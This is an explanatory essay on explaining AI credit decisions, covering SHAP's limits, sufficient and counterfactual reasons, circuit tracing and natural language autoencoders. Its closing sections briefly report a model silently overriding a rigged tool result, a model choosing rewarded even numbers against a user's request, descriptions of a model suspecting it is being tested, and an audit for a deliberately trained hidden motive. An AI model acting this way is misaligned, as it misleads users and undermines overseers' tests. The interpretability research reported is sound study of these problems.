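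The theorem doesn't apply to simple models such as weighted sums, and it is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a feature. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but none of the methods did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. A bank can do this if it can replay its decisions.

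More recent work shows that retraining a model can change how SHAP ranks its features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. If developers retrain it 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every feature. They found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also reports that equally accurate models can have different SHAP rankings, and recommends using a collection of explanations.

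These results are less damaging to explanations of a single decision than they may seem. The theorem concerns the overall importance of features in a model, whereas the applicant wants to know about one refusal, which came from one trained model. Caraker and colleagues can get a stable ranking by averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, but that average mostly describes models that played no part in the refusal. Their result does show that it may be a matter of luck whether this applicant's letter mentions income or debt.

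### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues concluded that better methods could not overcome these problems for complicated models. They conjectured that if a model has a useful explanation of this kind for every input, the model must be simple. To prove a version of this, they had to define "useful".

Suppose an auditor knows only what type of model the bank uses, such as a decision tree. Once the auditor learns that the model gave this applicant 34 per cent, they can rule out every tree that would have given a different figure. If the bank then supplies an explanation, the auditor can also rule out every tree that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one more model. This is a low standard, because the remaining models might still include every possible way of treating other applicants.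 An explanation is *informative* if it also makes the set of remaining models less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. To calculate it, an analyst picks some inputs at random and flips a coin to label each one +1 or −1. The analyst then finds the model in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and averages the quality of this match over many repetitions. If the set contains a model for every pattern of labels, the match is always perfect. The auditor then learns nothing from the set about how the bank treats those inputs, so an informative explanation has to lower the average.

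An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly accurate but rules out nothing. If a model is a weighted sum, its gradient and output together identify the whole model, so the gradient is highly informative under this definition. For a decision tree with three levels of questions, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient rules out only trees whose output jumps exactly at the applicant's figures, so it is non-trivial but uninformative.

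Günther and colleagues applied the definition to gradients, marginal SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule, such as "debt above £18,000 and income below £30,000", for which most similar cases that meet it get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

| Explanation | Models for which it is uninformative | Simpler models for which it is informative | Extra guarantee that makes it informative |
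| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | All functions with a slope at every point | Functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly | The gradient changes slowly near the input (slopes must still be limited) |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth | None proved |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth | The rule has no exceptions |
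| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth | No smaller change would alter the decision |

The proof for gradients is straightforward. If a model can bend arbitrarily sharply, someone could alter it in a tiny region around the applicant to give it any gradient there, without affecting anyone else. SHAP averages over a whole population, which makes it look harder to defeat, but its scores depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact figure with the applicant, such as an income of exactly £28,000. A deep enough tree can treat those people separately and still produce any pattern of decisions for a sample of others. This holds even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, if the contributions come from deep trees. SHAP had seemed most trustworthy for additive models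 because it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, measured from its average.

These results assume exact calculations and an honest bank, so more computing power or better intentions would not change them. But they concern what an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour on *other* inputs. Günther and colleagues consider the objection that an explanation of one decision need only be about that decision. They answer that all these methods examine the model's behaviour elsewhere, and that an explanation method can't be judged by one explanation alone. This is a good answer for an auditor, who wants to know how the bank treats people in general, but a weaker one for the applicant. A SHAP score of 0.6 can correctly describe how this refusal compares with the average even if it is uninformative about everyone else.

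Whether SHAP scores are informative also depends on what the auditor already knows. If a bank publishes the depth of its trees, its scores become informative under the definition. The definition only distinguishes some information from none, so the scores might still not be informative enough to be useful. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work. Nobody can yet say at what point a real credit model becomes too complicated for its scores to help.

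### Simpler models or broader explanations

One response is to use simple models from the start instead of trying to explain complicated ones. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, calling for an end to post-hoc explanations of high-stakes decisions because they are often wrong or misleading. She also disputes that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as a credit file. Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models often achieve higher accuracy. A bank could test this on its own data by training both kinds and comparing their accuracy.

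Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, that an explanation of a true black box must be unfaithful somewhere, or of unknown faithfulness. If a second, simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box, and nobody would need the explanation. This is an argument against using LIME's imitation as a substitute for the model. It has less force against an explanation that makes one limited, checkable claim, such as that the bank would have accepted the applicant if their debt had been £10,000. Such a claim can be completely true without describing the rest of the model.

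With a simple model such as the points system, the bank may not need attribution scores, because the model itself shows what each feature added. But the result for additive models shows that "simple" has to mean more than additive. If the points for debt rose and fell sharply with every pound owed, the score for £21,000 would not show what happens at £20,000.

A bank that keeps a complicated model could supplement a pointwise explanation by disclosing something general about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its estimates can change, or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds for every applicant within a given range. For example, it might guarantee that it refuses everyone with an income between £26,000 and £30,000 and a debt between £18,000 and £24,000. Publishing scores for more applicants wouldn't be enough, since a set of explanations is uninformative if each one is, as Günther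 and colleagues point out.

Outsiders would find such guarantees hard to check. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports an earlier finding that typical local explanations are accurate only in extremely small regions, which can shrink exponentially as the number of features grows. Testing them therefore takes a very large number of samples, and the applicant can't run the bank's model even once. SHAP and integrated gradients are exact mathematical functions of the model, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is too strong, at least for these methods, when it argues that post-hoc explanations can't help people contest decisions because they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. The applicant would still struggle to contest a decision using the scores, because many different models would have produced the same ones.

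### What kind of reason a score could identify

The explanatory reason for the refusal is that the model received a debt of £21,000. The score measures how much that fact raised the output compared with some reference, so it isn't itself a reason. At best, feature attributions pick out explanatory reasons and rank them for a particular comparison. The bank could accurately write, "Compared with our other applicants, your debt raised your estimated risk more than your income did." "Your debt was the main reason" is harder to defend, because under the "and" rule the debt would have had no effect without the low income.

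The scores can't establish a motivating reason. An engineer can calculate Shapley values for any function, including one that adds up a restaurant bill, and that function doesn't consider the price of a dish a reason for a higher total. A high score for debt is therefore no evidence that the model considered debt a reason to refuse.

The scores also don't show that refusing was right. A high score for postcode might help an applicant argue that the decision was unfair, but the argument would also need a premise about what lenders may take into account. If a debt had been mistyped, it would get the same score as a real debt of the same amount.

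## Sufficient, necessary and counterfactual reasons

Income and debt each scored 0.5 when the bank compared the applicant with someone who had neither problem, and the scores were the same whether the rule was to refuse people with both low income *and* high debt or people with either. Researchers who explain models using logic can tell these rules apart, and they call what they find "reasons". *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a *sufficient reason* as a set of facts about a case, none of them superfluous, that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In the paper's example, a college admits people who passed its entrance exam and also have a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before. Passing the exam and having work experience is one sufficient reason for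 admitting him, and passing the exam and having applied before is another.

A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that could flip the decision if they changed and everything else stayed the same, again with no unnecessary features. A *counterfactual explanation* also gives new values that would flip the decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender tells someone that it refused them a loan because they earned £30,000 and would have offered one if they had earned £45,000.

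For an applicant with both low income and high debt, the two rules give different results:

| | Refuse if income is low *and* debt is high | Refuse if income is low *or* debt is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient reasons | Low income and high debt together | Low income alone; high debt alone |
| Contrastive reasons | Income alone; debt alone | Income and debt together |
| Counterfactual explanations | "With a higher income, you would have got the loan"; "With a lower debt, you would have got the loan" | "With a higher income and a lower debt, you would have got the loan" |

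*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains that a complete list of sufficient reasons determines the complete list of contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each contrastive reason, because otherwise someone could change the decision without changing any of the features that supposedly guarantee it.

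Darwiche and Hirth call a fact *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. Under the "and" rule both facts are necessary, and under the "or" rule neither is. They allow the word "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason, so under the "or" rule the bank couldn't write that it refused the loan because of the applicant's debt. This is stricter than ordinary English, but it stops the bank from implying that paying off the debt would have been enough. The terms vary between papers. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses "necessary reason" for what others call a contrastive reason. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses "sufficient reason" for facts that would be enough for a *different* decision.

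Outsiders can test a claim that a reason is sufficient. If a bank explains a refusal by saying that low income and high debt guarantee one, a single applicant who had both and still got a loan from the bank would prove the explanation wrong.

### What a counterfactual guarantees

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision about them, contest it or get a better one next time, without the lender having to reveal its model. Ideally the explanation would describe the smallest change that would have altered the decision, but there are different ways to measure the size of a change.

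Under the points system, the applicant's debt of £21,000 brings the estimate to 5 + 21 = 26 per cent, above the bank's limit of 20, even without the 8 points for an income below £30,000. The debt is therefore the only sufficient reason, and income is not part of it, although income had a positive SHAP score. The applicant could get the loan by reducing the debt to just under £7,000, or by earning £2,000 more and reducing the debt to just under £15,000. The first option changes fewer features, but the second is probably much easier. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals for this sort of reason.

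Most counterfactual explanations describe one imaginary applicant, identical to the real one except for the stated changes. By the time the real applicant makes those changes, their age and address may have changed too. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add a list of the facts that must stay the same. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a job and low debt. The bank could tell an employed applicant with high debt, "If you pay off your debt and keep your job, we will lend to you, whatever else changes."

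Amgoud and Cooper state nine desirable properties of explanation methods as axioms and prove which combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always find an explanation, mention only facts that aren't already true of the applicant, and guarantee a different decision for everyone with those facts. For the employed applicant, low debt is the only change that could help, but the bank would still refuse someone with low debt and no job. To guarantee a different decision, the letter has to mention the job, which the applicant already has.

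It is also impossible for one method to always find an explanation, mention only facts already in the applicant's file, and guarantee that any change to those facts would alter the decision. For example, the relevant fact under the points system is a debt of £21,000, but the bank would still refuse the applicant if the debt were £20,000. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods give up the stronger guarantees and ensure only that the one altered case gets a different decision. This fits with Günther and colleagues' proof that a counterfactual can be uninformative about how a model treats other people.

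### How hard the reasons are to find

Software can find a sufficient reason with a simple procedure. It starts with all the applicant's features and tries leaving out each one in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the refusal, that feature stays out. After one pass, none of the features left can be removed without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee can be hard to check, because 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion possible applicants. For a decision tree, the software can quickly check the paths through the tree instead. For a neural network, the check is NP-hard, which means every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

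The procedure also may not find the *smallest* sufficient reason, which would make the shortest letter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. The smallest contrastive reason is easy to find for a decision tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network. Finding what would have to change can therefore be easier than finding what was enough for the refusal.

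Much of the difficulty comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, as in the "and" rule. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that add up separate contributions. If each contribution depends on one feature, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of features. If contributions can depend on small groups of features, finding that reason is, in the worst case, as hard as it is for any network. Refaeli and colleagues could still find it efficiently when the groups overlapped little.

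The bank might accept a weaker guarantee, where the set of features leads to a refusal in 95 per cent of cases. Such a set would usually be shorter, but it isn't easier to find. Adding a feature can lower that percentage as well as raise it, so leaving out features one by one no longer works reliably. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding such a set with no superfluous features is hard even for decision trees, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the size of the smallest one is hard. Bassan and colleagues found that the problem becomes much easier if the guarantee only has to hold on average over a fixed set of applicants. That would help an auditor studying the whole model more than it would help this applicant.

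These are worst-case results, and explanations for small models can often be computed in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues computed counterfactuals with guarantees for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets. Their program succeeded every time, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for models that combine many decision trees and 0.3 seconds for neural networks. However, the largest network had only 1,121 adjustable numbers, whereas Lucie's fictional SmartCredit has about 150,000. The explanations for the networks were also long, listing on average 2 features to change and about 21 to keep the same, in datasets that averaged only 27 features. A letter that detailed would be correct but not much use to most applicants.

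A bank might instead ask a language model to find the reason. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a security policy that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests based on ten features. The language models couldn't see the policy, but they could try altered requests and ask whether a set of features was sufficient. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features in 58 per cent of cases. Adding a sentence that told it to remove unnecessary features raised this to 75 per cent. A simple procedure that tries leaving out each feature in turn needs ten checks and always succeeds.

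Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a small language model on examples of that procedure. It scored 92 per cent on the original policy but only 48 per cent on three policies it had not seen. Its answers on the unseen policies were still sufficient 94 per cent of the time, so its main fault was including unnecessary features. In an audit log, these features would look like reasons for the decision even though they had made no difference to it.

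### From inputs to neurons

All these definitions depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. Suppose the bank's software applies the "or" rule by checking income first, and refuses anyone with a low income without reading the debt. High debt is still a sufficient reason for refusing this applicant, because it would have guaranteed a refusal whatever the income. But the debt played no part in this refusal, so it isn't an explanatory reason. To establish what brought about the refusal, an engineer has to look at how the software reached it.

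Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look at the individual units, or neurons, of a network. They start with a sample of cases, such as past applicants whose outcomes are known, and run the network on each one. The list of a neuron's activations across the sample is its *reasons vector*. They then calculate how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, such as "this applicant will fail to repay". To do this, they weight each case by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation, and see how much the weighting changes the odds that the proposition is true:

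strength = ½ × log(odds after weighting ÷ odds before weighting)

Suppose two of four past applicants failed to repay. A neuron has an activation of 1 for those two and −1 for the others. Before weighting, the odds of failure are 1 to 1. The weights are e for the two who failed and 1/e for the two who repaid, so the odds become e² to 1. The logarithm of e² is 2, and the strength is half of that, which is 1. A negative strength would mean the neuron counts against the proposition. Hornischer and Leitgeb combine several neurons by adding the neurons' vectors.

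They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they picked the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and changed their activations. For nine of the ten digits, the network then misclassified every image. Getting the network to classify images of other digits as a particular digit was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten numbers in the last layer turned a correct "positive" into "negative" in 97.9 per cent of cases, and the reverse change worked in 98.6 per cent. The changes were large, so it would help to know how often the same changes to randomly chosen neurons flip the answer.

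Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a digit-recognition network to have stronger reasons. It was as accurate as an ordinary network, and more accurate on images altered to fool it, scoring 78.6 per cent against 69.9 per cent at one level of alteration.

"Reason" here means a reason to believe something, as black clouds are a reason to expect rain. In the underlying theory, a reason raises the probability that an agent gives to a proposition. But the calculation, like that of Shapley values, also works for things that have no reasons, such as a barometer, so a neuron's strength measures only statistical support. The experiments that change activations add evidence that the neuron affects the output. Neither the calculation nor the experiments show that the network treats anything as counting in favour of refusing a loan.

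### A postcode as a sufficient reason

Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has high debt or lives in one of several listed postcodes, and an applicant with low debt lives in one of them. The postcode is the only sufficient reason for refusing this person, so even under Darwiche and Hirth's strict definition the bank can say that it refused the loan because of the postcode. It can also say that it would have lent to the same person two streets away, in an unlisted postcode, and an engineer could prove both statements.

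Yet the postcode may not justify the refusal. The bank may have put it on the list by mistake. Even if people there repay less often, which makes the postcode some evidence of risk, it may be wrong to hold the neighbours' debts against this applicant. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations describe only what a system in effect believes, which "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who thinks another person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn.

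Sufficient reasons can help an auditor find such cases. Darwiche and Hirth let the auditor mark some features as protected, and call a decision biased if changing only protected features would have changed it. Suppose the postcode is protected and another applicant from the same area has high debt. The debt is enough for a refusal, so refusing this applicant isn't biased. But the postcode is also a sufficient reason, and *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that when some but not all sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, the model is certain to make a biased decision about someone else. The auditor can therefore use one unbiased refusal to prove that the model is biased. But someone first has to decide that postcodes deserve protection and debts don't, and a proof about the model can't show whether that decision is right.

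## Causes inside the model

If a bank's software checks an applicant's income before their debt, an engineer can read the code and see that it stopped at a low income without checking the debt. A neural network has no such code, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what its activations represent and which of them led to the output.

A network can hold information that it never uses, so finding a fact in the activations doesn't show that it affected the decision. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing, but anyone could read the gender from it. Similarly, an engineer might find the applicant's postcode in a credit model's activations even though the postcode made no difference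 to the refusal. To find out whether it did, the engineer has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

### Finding features in the activations

Single neurons are usually a poor place to look for the causes of a decision, because most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

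A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network used to find these patterns, which are called features but are inside the model, unlike input features such as income. The autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, then approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. Developers train it to rebuild accurately while penalising it for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any one input. A researcher or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

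The training doesn't require a feature to match anything a person would recognise. The labels can also mislead, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, and a label can pass this test by describing something that often occurs alongside the feature's actual trigger. A feature labelled "heavy debt" might respond to missed payments instead, and nobody would notice until an applicant had one but not the other.

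*Circuits Updates* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one example, where a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77 per cent of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right message from ten, it was correct 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones.

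### Tracing one answer

Features alone don't show how a model got from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to connect features to one another. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and processing layers, which work on each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to predict the outputs of the processing layers, again using only a few features at a time. Each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

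Replacing the processing layers with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, a rough copy whose parts are easier to label. For an 18-layer language model, the best version chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of test prompts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about the same figure. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. The outputs then match exactly for that prompt, but only because of the corrections.

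With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

An *attribution graph* shows the features as points and these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person might, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

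In the graph, arrows ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" and "capital" features to features that make the word "Austin" more likely. Other arrows ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both routes seem to have contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the original answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should have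 had little effect.

### What rests on the replacement model

The answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the replacement. Šekrst and Geld accept that the graph's predictions would probably have failed if it had misrepresented the original. But the researchers changed the transcoder's features, which people had labeled and grouped. Lindsey and colleagues did this before measuring the effects of the changes, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. The swap is good evidence that the model used information about the state, but weaker evidence that the graph contains every important step.

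Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and its corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The cross-layer transcoder can also omit steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other in a long chain, which the cross-layer version left out. If the original model does use this chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but inaccurate.

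The original graphs also don't show why attention moves information between parts of the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that the model chose B because it had internally marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. A bank that asked a language model to choose between "(A) lend" and "(B) refuse" might get an equally unhelpful graph. A later extension of the method covers some of these attention steps. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the original graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

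### How much an intervention proves

An intervention can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Sutter and colleagues show how this can happen when researchers search for a combination of activations that gives the expected result.

Suppose one layer of a credit model contains two numbers, *p* and *r*. The number *p* is 1 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode and −1 otherwise, but nothing later in the model uses it. The model refuses the loan if *r* is above 0. Two applicants both have *r* = −0.5, so the model accepts both, but only the second lives in a listed postcode.

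A researcher guesses that the sum *p* + *r* represents the postcode's influence and that the difference *p* − *r* represents everything else. The first applicant's sum is −1.5 and their difference is −0.5. The researcher replaces the sum with the second applicant's, which is 0.5, and keeps the difference the same. This changes the first applicant's values to *p* = 0 and *r* = 0.5, so the model now refuses them. The postcode appears to have caused the refusal, although the model ignores the postcode.

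The researcher could notice the mistake in this small example because the model originally accepted both applicants. It would be harder to notice if people in the listed postcodes usually had high debts, because the model would refuse most of them anyway. Sutter and colleagues found similar false features in language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to count as faithful. The Dallas result is probably less vulnerable, because the transcoder's training didn't reward features for making swaps succeed.

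Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a related problem with tests of circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers usually test one by replacing the signals from the rest of the model, for example with zeros or activations from another prompt, and checking whether the output stays about the same. But the circuit then receives inputs it would not normally get, and it may score well only because it works on those inputs.

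Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by four automatic methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the usual score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers to new prompts. Restoring some of the normal signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, which suggests that the unusual inputs partly caused them. Like the usual score, this comparison tested circuits by replacing signals, so a circuit that reproduced more answers wasn't necessarily the real mechanism.

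### Turning activations into sentences

Graphs and circuits take a lot of skilled work to read. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, instead describes an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which uses two adapted copies of the language model under study. Researchers insert an activation into the first copy, the *verbaliser*, in place of an input word, and the verbaliser writes a short description of it. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

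Training reduces the following error, or loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h from z. The double bars with the square mean subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the results. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards h. The verbaliser learns through trial and error, using reinforcement learning, and gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

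This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that leads up to each activation. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. In early experiments without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions still improved.

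The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares lists of numbers, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the statements in a description are true.

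In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", ending the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, scaled up the difference, and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

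The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, though it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description therefore captured something that affects the rhyme, but in Opus 4.6 the relevant information may be mostly at other layers or spread over several tokens.

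NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test, but the search confirmed a specific and unusual prediction.

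The descriptions also contain false details. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example that included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

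### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description might contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score.

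In the loan case, a description might read, "The applicant owes £21,000, which the model is treating as grounds for refusal." Mentioning the debt and the refusal could be enough for a good reconstruction, even if the debt did not affect the decision. The reconstruction score therefore gives the applicant little reason to believe that the model treated the debt as grounds for refusal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the score. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods, as with the mouse rhyme and the faulty training data. In another case, researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported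 this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result and influenced the final answer more than the feature for 92 did. This check is especially relevant to the objection because it tested whether the information affected the answer as well as whether it was present.

Checks like this can leave the wording of a description in doubt. In another experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions and used the difference to alter the activations, as they had with the rhyme. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about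 the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation clearly affects the choice, but might represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs.

The same doubt applies to descriptions of a model suspecting that it is being tested. These descriptions were more common in safety tests than in real use, and became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. But an activation that responded to artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern without representing a suspicion. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden aims and deception, where a reliable tool would be most useful.

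The objection is valid for the reconstruction score, but it is weaker against using NLAs as a source of ideas to test. In one exercise, Anthropic had an AI auditor look for a hidden motive that developers had deliberately trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with other tools. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose testing claims by the method used for the rhyme. If editing a claim changes the reconstruction, researchers can use the difference to alter the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim.

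### Newer tests of the descriptions

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, later tested how much the score depends on individual claims by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a publicly released NLA. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation, but the score still seems to depend mainly on the general subject of the text.

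*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reported a similar result in October. A reconstructor correctly matched an activation to its own description, rather than one from a different conversation, in all 320 comparisons. It was correct only 60.2 per cent of the time when the alternative was a fluent copy of the right description with one false claim. There were just 35 of these comparisons, so the result could easily be chance. The false claims were also about the conversation, where anyone can check the facts. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on claims about what a model is doing internally, because there is no agreed record of the right answers.

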